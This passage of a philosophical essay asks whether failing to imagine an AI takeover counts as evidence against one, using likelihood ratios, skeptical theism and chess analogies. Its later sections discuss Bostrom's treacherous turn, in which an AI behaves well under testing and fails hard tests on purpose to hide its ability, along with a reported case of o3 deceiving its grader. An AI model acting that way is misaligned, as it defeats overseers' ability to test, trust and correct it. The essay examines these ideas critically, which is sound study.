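Most things this person can conceive of are possible, but so are most things they can't. They would therefore usually be wrong to conclude that something is impossible because they can't conceive of it.

Murphy supports the assumption about numbers by pairing each claim with its denial. "It will rain in Paris tomorrow" and "It won't rain in Paris tomorrow" are both possible, so this pair adds two possible claims. "17 is prime" and "17 isn't prime" add one possible claim and one impossible one. No pair adds two impossible claims, because the denial of an impossible claim is always possible. Impossible claims could outnumber possible ones only if people often judged a claim impossible while having no view about its denial, and Murphy expects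 this to be rare.

His result also works in reverse, so if a person's successes at conceiving are unreliable, their failures are too. This is very close to the parity argument, but it doesn't need the premise about a shared faculty. Murphy thinks that premise isn't enough to support the argument. Success and failure draw on the same mental resources, whether conceiving means imagining a situation or checking for a contradiction, but trusting success still doesn't require trusting failure.

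Skeptics have two ways to avoid the conclusion. First, Murphy's proof applies only to someone whose successes at imagining are wrong about what is possible at least half the time. Ng accepts that extinction from AI is possible but objects that most possible things don't happen. Second, Murphy includes only claims on which a person reaches a verdict. Ng sees no plausible path to extinction but doesn't conclude that it is impossible, so his failure to imagine one doesn't belong in the table. Andreessen's failure does belong there, because he calls the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity a category error.

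### Claims that are necessarily true or false

People can be reliable about one subject and unreliable about another. Murphy's example is a person with poor color vision who may still see shapes well. So he also asks whether imagining something and being unable to imagine it deserve the same trust within a single subject. The answer for mathematics differs from the answer for most other subjects.

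A mathematical claim is either necessarily true or necessarily false. Murphy therefore recommends a *tandem rule* for mathematics: find a claim conceivable if and only if you find its denial inconceivable. For example, someone who can apparently conceive of 91 being prime should try to conceive of its not being prime. If they can do that too, one of their two verdicts is wrong, and they should do the division. (91 is 7 times 13.)

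For people who follow the rule, failing to conceive of something is as reliable a guide as succeeding. Each pair of claims produces one success and one failure, and both are right or both are wrong. For example, 91 is not prime, so someone who can conceive of its not being prime, but not of its being prime, is right both times, while someone who does the reverse is wrong both times.

Whether a particular machine wants something depends on how people built it. But "machines cannot want" seems to be either necessarily true or necessarily false, just like "91 is prime". This follows from the logic that philosophers most often use for possibility in the broadest sense, in which anything that is possible couldn't have been impossible.

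Chess programs already settle the matter for functional wanting, but the tandem rule is useful for felt wanting. Many people can conceive of a machine that feels desire, and can also conceive of feeling being beyond any machine. They are like someone who can conceive of 91 being prime and of its not being prime, except that they have no calculation to settle the question. They should admit that they don't know. A skeptic who finds only the feeling machine inconceivable does follow the rule. But he then has to trust his failures to imagine things on this subject exactly as much as his successes, so he can't call his imagination unreliable and still treat its failures as evidence.

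"AI will take over" and its denial are both possible, so the claim isn't of this kind. The tandem rule would be bad advice here, because it would require anyone who can conceive of a takeover to find it inconceivable that people stay in control.

### Infinitely many claims

Steffensen doubts that Murphy can count claims at all. There are presumably infinitely many possible claims and infinitely many impossible ones, and neither infinity seems larger. Similarly, there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, even though there seem to be fewer, because every whole number can be paired with its double.

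Using proportions instead of totals doesn't help much, because the proportion can depend on the order of counting. If you count through the whole numbers in the usual order, half are even, but if you take two odd numbers for every even one, a third are, and you never run out of either.

Makins (2024), in *Justified belief and possible worlds*, argues that the problem extends beyond Murphy's proof to any theory that measures reliability by the share of possible worlds in which a belief is true. Suppose a factory makes cubic boxes with edges of up to 2 meters, and someone believes that the next box will have edges of at most 1 meter. In what share of the possibilities are they right?

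- Edges can be up to 2 meters long, so half of the range fits the belief.
- Faces can be up to 4 square meters, and the belief requires at most 1, so a quarter of the range fits.
- Volumes can be up to 8 cubic meters, and the belief requires at most 1, so an eighth of the range fits.

These describe exactly the same boxes, so there is no single answer to how often the belief would be true.

The natural reply is to count over a smaller range of cases. In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, Buijsman considers someone who forms beliefs from the output of an AI system that is reliable over a substantial local range but unreliable over all possible inputs. Buijsman argues against judging the person's beliefs by all possible cases. Similarly, one could count only the claims of a given kind that a person has actually tried to conceive.

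That gives Murphy a finite list, but it weakens his argument that possible claims are at least as numerous as impossible ones. The argument depended on pairing each claim with its denial, and people don't choose what to think about in pairs. A logician who looks for contradictions may mostly try to imagine impossible claims. So whether trusting a failure to imagine something requires trusting a success depends on which list of claims someone uses, and two people could reasonably use different ones.

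### How far the evidence should move someone

Murphy reads his table by rows, asking what share of everything a person conceived is possible. That share depends partly on the person's ability and partly on how many possible claims they happened to try.

Doctors face the same difficulty with medical tests. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer that is positive for 72 percent of men who have the cancer and 7 percent of men who don't. For an 80-year-old man with an 80 percent chance of having the cancer before the test, a positive result raises the chance to about 97 percent. For a 25-year-old who started with a 0.5 percent chance, a positive result leaves it below 5 percent. The test is equally good in both cases, but the disease is much rarer among young men.

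Doctors measure the test itself by reading the table by columns. They check how often the test is positive among people who have the disease and among people who don't. When the test is conceiving, the first rate is the hit rate, the share of possible claims that a person conceives. In the table above, it is 60 out of 100, or 60 percent. The second is the false alarm rate, the share of impossible claims that the person conceives, which is 20 out of 50, or 40 percent.

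The strength of a piece of evidence is its *likelihood ratio*: how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If *h* is the hit rate and *f* is the false alarm rate, then the ratios for the claim that something is possible are

success: *h* / *f*

failure: (1 − *h*) / (1 − *f*)

A ratio of 1 means the evidence is worthless. The further the ratio is above 1, the more the evidence supports the claim, and the further it is below 1, the more the evidence counts against the claim. In the example, success has a ratio of 60/40, or 1.5, and failure has a ratio of 40/60, or about 0.67.

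These ratios determine how far people should change their minds. The odds of a claim are its chance of being true divided by its chance of being false, and multiplying the old odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new ones. Since the person considered 100 possible claims and 50 impossible ones, the odds that a given claim is possible start at 2 to 1. They rise to 3 to 1 after a success and fall to 4 to 3 after a failure.

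So a failure raises the chance that the claim is impossible from 33 percent to 43 percent. Murphy would call this person's failures unreliable, because 43 percent is less than half. But a failure is exactly as strong evidence as a success, because a success multiplies the odds that the claim is possible by 1.5 and a failure divides them by 1.5. The successes are right more often only because the person tried twice as many possible claims as impossible ones.

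A negative blood test for the 80-year-old works the same way. Habibzadeh calculates that it lowers his chance of cancer from 80 percent to 55 percent. A doctor who told every such patient he was healthy would be wrong more often than right, but ignoring the result would be foolish.

The parity argument is about how much weight to give evidence, so likelihood ratios suit it better than the share of verdicts that are correct. Someone can give proper weight to a failure to imagine takeover without concluding that takeover is impossible, or even unlikely.

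### When success is worthless

Suppose a skeptic thinks that imagining something is no evidence that it is possible, because people imagine impossible things just as readily as possible ones. Then *h* equals *f*, and success has a ratio of 1. But 1 − *h* then equals 1 − *f*, so failure also has a ratio of 1 and is no evidence either. This part of the parity argument is correct whatever the rates are and however many claims there are.

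Yudkowsky explains the general principle in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. For any hypothesis *H* and any evidence *E* that might turn up,

P(*H*) = P(*H* | *E*) P(*E*) + P(*H* | not *E*) P(not *E*)

A person's current confidence in a claim must equal the average of the confidence they would have after seeing the evidence and after not seeing it, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If seeing the evidence would raise their confidence, not seeing it has to lower it.

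Yudkowsky illustrates the mistake with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. The court took an evil life as proof that the accused woman was guilty, but it also took a good life as proof, since witches try to seem virtuous. A skeptic would be making the same mistake by counting a vivid AI takeover story against takeover, because it sounds like a film, and also counting the lack of a vivid story against it. So would a risk proponent who took every vivid story as a warning and every failure to imagine one as a sign that people are blind to the danger.

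Few skeptics say that imagination is worthless. If it is merely a poor guide, Yudkowsky's principle allows imagining a takeover and failing to imagine one to differ in strength as evidence. The expected changes in belief in each direction must cancel out, but a very likely result that changes belief slightly can balance a very unlikely result that changes it a lot.

### When unequal discounts are coherent

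A piece of evidence can be very strong even when its absence is nearly worthless as evidence. Eells and Fitelson (2002), in *Symmetries and Asymmetries in Evidential Support*, give the example of drawing a card at random from a standard deck. Learning that the card is the seven of spades proves that it is black, but learning that it is not the seven of spades only lowers the chance that it is black from 50 percent to about 49 percent.

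It can also work the other way around. In their other example, researchers have examined thousands of ravens and are almost certain that all ravens are black. Another object that fits the theory would add very little evidence, but a white raven would refute it.

Eells and Fitelson defend a different symmetry. They think evidence supports a hypothesis exactly as much as it undermines the hypothesis's denial, because raising the probability of one lowers the probability of the other by the same amount. So a good takeover story weakens the case against takeover as much as it strengthens the case for it. But this symmetry doesn't determine how much the absence of a story should count. They used their examples to test five proposed measures of evidential support, and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio was one of only two that passed.

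The same inequality appears in conceiving, as two imaginary people show:

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Ratio for success | Ratio for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Imagines almost anything** | 98% | 80% | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| **Imagines very little** | 30% | 3% | 10 | 0.72 |

The first person can conceive of most impossible things, so conceiving of something tells them almost nothing about whether it is possible. But they rarely fail to conceive of something possible, so a failure is a strong sign that the thing is impossible. The second person rarely conceives of something impossible, which makes their successes strong evidence of possibility. Their failures are only weak evidence of impossibility, because they also fail to conceive of most possible things. For comparison, medical researchers treat a ratio above 10 as strong evidence for a condition and a ratio below 0.1 as strong evidence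 against it, according to *Questioning the "SPIN and SNOUT" rule in clinical testing* (Baeyens, Serrien and colleagues, 2019).

Suppose the first person starts out 50 percent confident that a claim is possible. They have an 89 percent chance of conceiving of it, which would raise their estimate to 55 percent, and an 11 percent chance of failing, which would lower it to 9 percent. Weighted by their probabilities, the rise and the fall cancel out, as Yudkowsky's principle requires.

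There is a simple test for which kind of evidence is stronger. As long as *h* is greater than *f*, failure is stronger than success when

(1 − *f*) / (1 − *h*) > *h* / *f*

and a little algebra reduces this to

*h* + *f* > 1

Failures deserve more weight than successes if the two rates add up to more than 100 percent, less weight if the total is under 100, and equal weight if it is exactly 100, as in the example with rates of 60 and 40 percent.

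So a skeptic who is like the first person in the table can, without a double standard, treat takeover stories as nearly worthless and a failure to imagine takeover as strong evidence against it. A risk proponent who is like the second person can just as reasonably trust takeover stories and dismiss failures to imagine takeover.

The first person is also a counterexample to Murphy's claim that his results hold however strict the standard of reliability is. Suppose this person tries 100 possible claims and 100 impossible ones, and that a method has to be right 90 percent of the time to count as reliable. They fail on 2 possible claims and 20 impossible ones, so 91 percent of their failures are right. They succeed on 98 possible claims and 80 impossible ones, so only 55 percent of their successes are right. Murphy's proof works if reliable means right more often than not, but with a stricter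 standard like this one, a person can trust their failures without trusting their successes.

### The hit rate has to be very high

A skeptic might reason that he has a good imagination, so if AI could take over, he would probably have seen how. But the strength of this evidence also depends on how likely he would be to imagine a takeover if AI couldn't take over. Baeyens and colleagues describe a test for a type of shoulder injury that is positive for 66 percent of shoulders with the injury and 64 percent of those without it. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.94, so it barely changes the probability that the shoulder is injured.

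If the false alarm rate is high, failing to conceive of something is strong evidence that it is impossible only if the hit rate is very high. Suppose a person can conceive of 80 percent of impossible things. If their hit rate is 98 percent, they are 0.1 times as likely to fail to conceive of a possible thing as an impossible one. That ratio rises to 0.25 at a hit rate of 95 percent, 0.5 at 90 percent, and 0.75 at 85 percent. Someone who thinks their hit rate is 98 percent when it is 90 percent will therefore treat a failure as five times stronger evidence than it is.

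This matters because people have a hard time knowing how often they miss a possibility, since they can't easily list the ones they missed.

### From possible to probable

Murphy's proof and the examples so far concern what is possible. Both sides agree that AI takeover is possible, so the table becomes more relevant if its columns show what actually happens. The likelihood ratios work the same way, but the hit rate is now the share of actual events that a person could conceive of beforehand.

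The proportions change a great deal, however. In Murphy's table, possible claims are at least as common as impossible ones. But most of the dramatic events that people propose never happen. Suppose that people propose 1,000 dramatic events and 20 of them come about, and that someone has the same rates as before, 60 and 40 percent:

| | Happens | Never happens | Share of verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
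| **Conceived** | 12 | 392 | 3% |
| **Not conceived** | 8 | 588 | 99% |

If 98 percent of the proposed events are never going to happen, a person who rules out everything they can't conceive of will almost always be right, and one who predicts everything they can conceive of will almost always be wrong. The skeptic's success comes mostly from how rare the events are. Failing to conceive of an event raises the chance that it won't happen only from 98 percent to about 99 percent. The person's ability hasn't changed, and the ratios are still 1.5 and 0.67.

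So skeptics shouldn't take much encouragement from having been right about many past scares. Someone who dismissed all 1,000 events without thinking about any of them would have been right 98 percent of the time. This is a good reason to start with a low probability for any dramatic event, but not a reason to trust one's inability to imagine it.

The link between trusting success and trusting failure also changes direction. Murphy showed that if impossible claims outnumber possible ones, trusting success requires trusting failure. He thought that no subject had more impossible claims than possible ones, but dramatic events that don't happen probably outnumber those that do in most subjects. If so, a risk proponent who thinks that most of the dramatic events people can conceive of will happen must also accept that most of those they can't conceive of won't. A skeptic who trusts failures can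 still distrust successes.

This reversal depends on which claims are counted. "AI will never take over" is also a claim about the future, and if the list includes every dramatic event along with its denial, exactly half of the claims come true. The likelihood ratios are useful partly because they separate the strength of the evidence from such choices about the starting odds.

### Which rates fit AI takeover

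Hit rates and false alarm rates depend on what someone counts as conceiving, just as a medical test's rates depend on the cut-off doctors choose for calling a numerical result positive. As Habibzadeh explains, if doctors raise the cut-off, the test catches fewer sick people but also gives fewer healthy people a positive result.

When skeptics say that people can imagine almost anything, they have in mind a low cut-off for what counts as imagining. Almost anyone can form a rough idea of AI taking over the world, or of an alien invasion. At this cut-off, the rates may well be close to 98 and 80 percent, and success is nearly worthless as evidence. A skeptic's failure at something this easy might be strong evidence, but Ng, who listed the steps for the Senate, didn't fail.

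Ng reports seeing no *plausible path*, which is a much higher cut-off. Fewer false dangers pass it, but fewer real ones do too, since people can rarely lay out a plausible path to a new kind of event in advance. Someone in 1900 might have had a rough idea of a bomb that could destroy a city, but not a plausible account of how to make one, because nobody had discovered nuclear fission. At this higher cut-off, probably closer to 30 percent of real dangers and 3 percent of false ones pass, which puts the ratio for failing to see a path nearer 0.72 than 0.1.

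A skeptic makes a mistake if he uses a low standard for imagining takeover when he discounts other people's successes, then a high one when he relies on his own failure. In each case he uses the standard that suits his conclusion. He could avoid this by asking whether takeover stories meet the high standard he says he can't meet.

Risk proponents can't simply claim the ratio of 10, though, because it requires them to find a plausible path to only 3 percent of the dangers that never come about. Tversky and Kahneman's experiments suggest that detail makes even unlikely stories convincing, so the true rate is probably much higher. If the hit rate were 40 percent and the false alarm rate were 25 percent, finding a path would have a ratio of 1.6 and failing to find one would have a ratio of 0.8. These numbers are guesses, but they seem more realistic for takeover than either row of the earlier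 table, and if they are right, both kinds of evidence are weak.

Applying a hit rate from one subject to another is also risky. An engineer who has foreseen almost every way her bridges could fail may have a hit rate of 98 percent for bridges, but nobody has had the chance to earn such a record with machines smarter than people. Even the error rates of medical tests vary more than the theory suggests. Habibzadeh cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, covering 416 studies, which found that tests tend to give more false positives where the disease is more common. Baeyens and colleagues write that tests for shoulder injuries look better in published studies because surgeons often try them on patients whom other doctors have already selected.

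Failing to imagine a takeover can lower an estimate only so far, even when the failure is strong evidence. Someone who starts with a 10 percent chance of takeover and then fails to imagine one should lower their estimate to about 8 percent if the likelihood ratio is 0.8, and to about 1 percent if it is 0.1. To reach the 1 in 10 million that Ng gave the Senate for his route to extinction, they would need six independent failures with a ratio of 0.1. An estimate as low as Ng's therefore has to rest almost entirely on other reasons, such as his confidence that other AI systems would stop a rogue one.

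### One person fails and another succeeds

Murphy's proof concerns one person's successes and failures at one time, but the most familiar situation in the AI debate involves two people, one who says they can see how a takeover would happen and another who says they can't.

If one person can imagine an AI takeover and another cannot, and they reached their results independently, an onlooker can multiply the likelihood ratios of the two results. Suppose each person had a 60 percent chance of imagining a takeover if the danger is real and a 40 percent chance if it isn't. The product is then 1, and the onlooker's belief should not change. With rates of 98 and 80 percent, the product is about 0.12, so the onlooker should think the danger less likely to be real. With rates of 30 and 3 percent, the product is about 7, so the onlooker should think it more likely. When the two people's rates differ,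 the onlooker has to ask who is better at telling real dangers from imaginary ones, and a reputation for being smart is only loosely related to that.

The results are rarely independent. Two risk proponents who learned the same scenario from the same book provide little more evidence than one. The same is true of two skeptics who think of AI as an ordinary tool because they have spent their careers in the same kind of company.

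Numbers of people matter in a less obvious way too. Suppose 100 people each try to find a plausible path to some danger, with a hit rate of 30 percent and a false alarm rate of 3 percent. A single person's success has a ratio of 10. But even if the danger isn't real, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one of the 100 will find a path that convinces them:

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

When many people look for a plausible path to AI takeover, someone is almost certain to find one if the danger is real, and nearly as likely to find one if it isn't. Learning only that someone has found a path is therefore almost no evidence of danger, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.05. People who find a path are also the most likely to write books about it, while those who find nothing tend to move on to something else. Learning only that someone sees no path is also weak evidence, because when enough people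 look, we should expect some to find nothing whether or not the danger is real.

An onlooker would learn more from the share of people who succeed. If the 100 people worked independently, about 30 would find a path to a real danger, compared with about 3 for an unreal one. But the onlooker would need to know about everyone who tried, not just those who spoke up afterward.

People can also check a claim directly, which is better than comparing reports. Suppose one chess player can't find a checkmate in three moves, and another says there is one. The second player can show the moves, and the first can look for an escape. This settles whether the moves work, so nobody needs to work out which player is right more often.

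A takeover story is harder to check than a chess problem, but a similar exchange is possible. Someone who believes in the risk can describe the path, and the skeptic can say which step fails. If the skeptic finds a fatal flaw, even people who found the story convincing should stop giving it weight. If he finds no flaw and had never considered that path, he should raise his estimate of the risk by the probability he assigns to the path, which may be very small.

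## When not seeing a way is evidence that there is none

Failing to see a path to AI takeover is evidence that there is none only if the person would probably have seen one if it existed. Wykstra proposed this condition in the debate about God and evil, and other philosophers have been criticizing and revising it for forty years. The condition applies to both sides of the AI debate, since risk proponents also argue from what they can't see.

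### The elephant and the needle

Wykstra was answering an argument William Rowe made in 1979 about a fawn that is badly burned in a forest fire started by lightning and suffers for days before it dies. Rowe held that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow this only for the sake of some greater good. He could think of no good that required it, so he concluded that there probably was none, and therefore no such God. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evidential Problem of Evil* sets out his argument in full.

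Wykstra (1984), in *The humean obstacle to evidential arguments from suffering*, objected to the step from "I can think of no reason" to "there is no reason". He argued that people may take that step only if they can reasonably believe that they would probably notice a reason if there were one. He compared people to a month-old baby, who can't see why its parents allow most of the pains it suffers. Philosophers call the step a "noseeum inference", after a biting insect almost too small to see.

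The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* gives the example of someone who looks around their office and sees no elephant. They can conclude that there is none, because they would have seen it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* contrasts this with a doctor who drops a needle on the floor, sees nothing on it and announces that it is free of germs. A needle covered in germs would look the same, even to a doctor with excellent eyesight who looked for an hour.

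A person can meet the condition for one question and fail it for a closely related one. A chess beginner who knows the rules can work out whether a player can get out of check, because the only ways are to move the king, block the attack or capture the attacker, and she can try them all. She can't tell by looking whether the player has a plan that wins in thirty moves. So one of the standard examples of a bad noseeum inference can be a good inference if the beginner knows the rules. In that example, a beginner watches the former world champion Garry Kasparov play the computer Deep Blue, can't see how Deep Blue could get out of check, and concludes that it can't.

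### Putting a number on the condition

Wykstra's first version of the condition seems to forbid some good reasoning. Suppose a day care center has told a father that his child slept at nap time every day for three months. He can sensibly expect the child to sleep today, yet he would have the same reports if today were the exception.

Wykstra and Timothy Perrine responded by restating the condition in terms of probability. In the version that Perrine, in *On An Epistemic Cornerstone of Skeptical Theism*, defends, evidence *E* can take someone from 50 percent confidence or less in a claim *H* to 99 percent or more only if

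P(*E* | not *H*) < 0.5

Here *H* is "there is no way" and *E* is "I see no way". So the left side is the chance of missing a way that exists, which is 1 minus the hit rate.

This is a low bar. Suppose someone starts out 50 percent confident that there is no way, would never imagine a way that wasn't there, and has a chance *m* of missing one that was. After failing to see a way, their confidence that there is none should be

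1 / (1 + *m*)

If people who see no way for AI to take over would miss a real way 40 percent of the time, they pass Perrine's test, but their confidence that there is none should rise only from 50 to 71 percent. To reach 99 percent, they would have to miss a real way only about 1 percent of the time. This calculation overstates how confident they should be, because it ignores that people also imagine ways that don't exist.

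### Ways an AI could take control

"I see no way an AI could take control" covers many smaller questions, and in some of them a way would be easy to notice if it existed. For example, an AI has to run on computers, which need electricity. If there were a way to run a data center without power, engineers would very probably know about it, so a skeptic can treat not having heard of one as good evidence that there is none.

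Looking for a flaw that would let an intruder into a power grid's control software is more like looking for germs. Security researchers keep finding holes in programs that experts had used and inspected for years without noticing them. The same goes for judging how easily an AI could talk a technician into something, or what it could do with a biology lab. The more capable the AI, the more of the questions are of this kind, because the risk depends on the ways to take over that the AI could find, and the skeptic is reporting only those a person can find.

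A skeptic might instead examine a dozen proposed routes to takeover, find each of them blocked, and infer that the rest are blocked too. The philosopher Michael Bergmann has a condition for this kind of reasoning too, which is that the examples must be representative. A gardener who has grown only habaneros shouldn't draw conclusions about all hot peppers. The proposed routes are an unusual sample, since people thought of all of them and most were simple enough to explain in a book. They may still be a fair guide to what an AI of roughly human ability would try.

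Rowe had a good reply to comparisons between God and a chess master. Kasparov has a reason to hide his plans, but a loving God would want people to understand why they suffer, or would at least comfort them. So people should expect to see God's reasons, and not seeing any is evidence that there are none. No similar reply helps the skeptic about AI, because an AI that planned to take control would have the same reason as Kasparov to hide its plan. Finding no sign of a plan is therefore weaker evidence against one than it would be if the AI had no reason to hide it.

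### Losing to a player whose moves you can't name

When people ask exactly how an AI would win, risk proponents cite Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with the chess engine Stockfish. An amateur playing Stockfish can predict that they will lose, but not the moves. Yudkowsky and Soares write in "Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?", a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that they would have to be at least as good at chess as Stockfish to predict the moves.

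Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* explains why such predictions work. Suppose a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive. To predict your arrival, you need to know that your friend wants you to catch your flight, knows the city and plans well enough to get you there. With Kasparov, you need to know that he is trying to win and that he is very good at it.

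So it is unreasonable to reject a prediction of defeat only because nobody can list the moves. That weakens Ng's complaint that the arguments he heard were vague, since a prediction can be vague about the steps and still be right about the outcome. But someone who expects to lose to Stockfish knows its goal from the rules of chess and its strength from its results against other players. Nobody has either kind of knowledge about an AI that doesn't exist yet. Risk proponents try to make up for the unknown goal by arguing that control is useful for almost any goal, as it was for the AI that delivers parcels. If that argument fails, the comparison with chess can't replace it, because knowing that an AI is skilled isn't enough to predict what it will bring about without knowing its goal.

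### Starting without a queen

Chess players also begin with equal forces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested what happens when they don't. He is rated about 1100, which is ordinary for an amateur, and he played Stockfish 14, which is rated about 3549. From an equal start, the standard formula gives him one chance in 1.3 million. When Stockfish started without its queen, he won nine games out of ten, mostly by avoiding blunders and trading pieces whenever he could. Stockfish won about half the games when it started without two bishops, and nearly all of them when it started without a rook.

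titotal's point was that a rogue AI might start far behind. If people discovered it early, it could have all the world's armies against it while it still depended on them for electricity, and "it's somewhat hard to outthink a missile". He admitted that his games can't show how large a head start people would need, and that secrets, betrayal and new technology all favor the more intelligent side.

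His result also depended on which program he played. Stockfish chooses its moves as if its opponent will find the best reply, which works badly when it is losing and needs the opponent to make a mistake. Programmers have since adapted another program, Leela, to play without a queen against people who make human mistakes. In *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman (2025) reported that, in games of about three minutes a side, people needed a rating of 2767 on the website Lichess to break even with Leela when it had the white pieces. They needed 2607 when it had the black. titotal's rating for fast games on that site was 1200.

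Strong players with enough time can still beat Leela when it starts without a queen, so titotal was right that a large enough advantage makes up for a lack of skill. But an amateur who had played only Stockfish would have badly overestimated how safe an extra queen made him, and he could not have learned this from those games.

Skeptics sometimes point to simple things that AI gets wrong. The post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a blocked position in which White has extra pieces that can't do anything. A person can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish rates it as winning for White. Stockfish would still beat that person in almost any real game. An AI could likewise fail at some simple things and still be far better than people at whatever a takeover requires.

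The fixed rules of chess are a harder problem for the comparison. Both players see the whole board and nobody can add a piece, so a program can calculate a long way ahead. Plans in the world run into accidents, hidden facts and other people's plans. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, reject the picture of an AI that takes control by playing "3-dimensional chess". People can also do things that no chess player can, such as putting an off switch in every data center or refusing to turn the AI on.

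### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that testing an AI might not reveal whether it is dangerous. Developers could keep the AI in a closed simulation, watch how it behaves over many trials, and release it only if it never does any harm. But an AI with bad goals could realize that people were testing it and behave well until it was too strong for them to stop. Bostrom called the later change in its behavior the treacherous turn. The AI might also fail some of the harder tests on purpose to hide how capable it had become.

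The legal scholar John Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), noticed that this is Wykstra's reasoning. Skeptical theists defend belief in God by doubting that humans can judge God's reasons. They hold that an evil which seems pointless may not be, much as Bostrom holds that an AI which seems safe may be dangerous. Both say that people can't infer how things are from how they seem, because a much more intelligent being is involved and people see only a little of what it is doing.

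Critics of skeptical theism say it proves too much. Suppose you find a child tied to a tree in the woods, bleeding to death. You would normally help at once. But if you think any suffering might serve some good you can't see, then for all you know you ought to leave the child alone. The critics find this conclusion unacceptable and think skeptical theists should give up their view because of it.

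Danaher thinks the idea of the treacherous turn creates a similar problem, though only for how people deal with AI. If an AI can hide its intelligence, one may already be doing so. In 2015 he gave Google's self-driving car and IBM's Watson, a computer that had won a television quiz, as examples of systems that might be biding their time. He drew two opposite conclusions from this and didn't choose between them.

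One conclusion is that Bostrom's idea of a treacherous turn is absurd, because people routinely and successfully judge machines by how they have behaved so far. Danaher compares Bostrom to David Hume, who pointed out that no number of past sunrises proves that the sun will rise tomorrow. Hume was right, but people sensibly ignore his doubt when they plan for the next day. If the treacherous turn is the same doubt applied only to AI, people can ignore it too and go on testing cautiously.

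The other conclusion is that people should be far more alarmed than even Bostrom was. Perhaps his scenarios seem outlandish only because people are used to what beings like themselves can do. If so, they have no idea how a superintelligence would reason, and they can't tell whether the benefits it brings are part of something worse. They should shut down all AI research and hope it isn't already too late. Danaher adds that this conclusion is stronger for AI than its counterpart is for God. If God made everything, everything people see is some evidence of what God wants, whereas a few tests in a closed simulation are very limited evidence of what an AI wants.

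The comparison with Hume is the weakest part of the case for absurdity. The sun's behavior doesn't depend on whether people trust it, but an AI with bad goals would have a reason to behave differently once it was trusted. A bank doesn't treat a cashier's month of honest work under a camera as proof of what he would do alone with the vault, but it can still learn about him by checking the books when he isn't expecting it.

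Wykstra's condition also applies to testing AI. Passing a test is evidence that an AI is safe only to the extent that the test would probably have caught one with bad goals. If safe AIs always pass a test and dangerous ones pass 90 percent of the time, someone who thought an AI was equally likely to be safe or dangerous should lower the chance of danger only from 50 to 47 percent when it passes. If dangerous ones passed only 10 percent of the time, the chance would fall to 9 percent. Running the weak test a thousand times wouldn't help much, because an AI that recognized it once would probably recognize it again. Tests that the AI can't recognize would provide stronger evidence, as would ways of reading its internal workings that it can't fake.

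Since 2015, developers have seen AI systems deceive people. For example, researchers could see o3 break its promises to suit its grader. Such cases make the treacherous turn less outlandish now than Danaher could reasonably have found it in 2015. They also show that some deception is visible, so people don't have to distrust every test equally.

Danaher ends by asking what standard of possibility the debate should use. He worries that merely possible scenarios take on great practical importance once someone imagines an AI powerful enough to carry them out. Bostrom's reasons for taking extinction seriously don't require so low a standard. As Danaher reads him, a risk needn't be likely to deserve attention, and a 5 or 10 percent chance might be enough, but an infinitesimal one isn't. So a risk proponent who brings up the treacherous turn should give some reason to think its chance is closer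 to 5 percent than to zero. It isn't enough that no test could rule it out, because no test could rule out Hume's example of the sun not rising tomorrow either.

### When nobody can find an alternative

Scientists sometimes defend a theory by saying that nobody has come up with a rival. Physicists say this about string theory, which has almost no direct experimental support. In *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015), Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger asked whether the failure to find a rival supports a theory or only reflects a lack of ideas.

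They proved that it can be a real one. Let *T* be the claim that the theory fits all the evidence in its field, including evidence nobody has collected yet, and let *F* be the fact that scientists have looked hard for an alternative and found none. Then

P(*T* | *F*) > P(*T*)

under some fairly mild assumptions. Scientists have to be unsure how many alternatives exist. The more there are, the likelier scientists must be to find one, and the less likely it must be that the theory they already have is right. And the failed search has to bear on the theory only by way of the number of alternatives. Someone who is certain that every theory has infinitely many alternatives learns nothing from a failure to find one.

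The proof shows that the support exists but not how strong it is. A search can also fail because the problem is hard. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a theory has no rival and, independently, a 50 percent chance that rivals are hard to find. If there is a rival, scientists will find it 90 percent of the time when that is easy and 10 percent when it is hard. If they find nothing, the chance that there is no rival should rise to 67 percent, and the chance that the problem is hard should rise to 63 percent. If they had started out 90 percent sure that it was hard, the chance that there is no rival would rise only to 55 percent.

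The philosopher Kyle Stanford had already given a reason to think such problems are usually hard. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fit their evidence as well as the ones they believed, and that later scientists accepted. Charles Darwin, for example, supposed that every part of a parent's body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and build the same parts in the child. On Stanford's account, Darwin didn't seriously consider that parent and child might resemble each other because both had grown from the same inherited material, even though no experiment had ruled this out.

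Stanford's examples don't refute the inequality, but they suggest that it is often a weak reason for belief. They come from attempts to explain things nobody could observe directly, so they have little bearing on a plumber who can find only one explanation for a leak. Advanced AI is much more like heredity in Darwin's time, because people are reasoning about a process they can't yet observe, with whatever concepts they happen to have. This applies both to a skeptic who can't find a route to takeover and to anyone who can't find a way to make a superintelligence safe.

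### "Any easy fixes"

Soares has spent more than a decade working on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. In a 2025 Clearer Thinking podcast interview, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, the host asked him how things might have gone if people built superhuman AI and it turned out well. Soares said this would be very surprising and suggested that perhaps there was "some miracle team that's been working in private". Apart from that, most of his hope was that people would back off. Ng reports the opposite difficulty, that he sees no plausible path to extinction.

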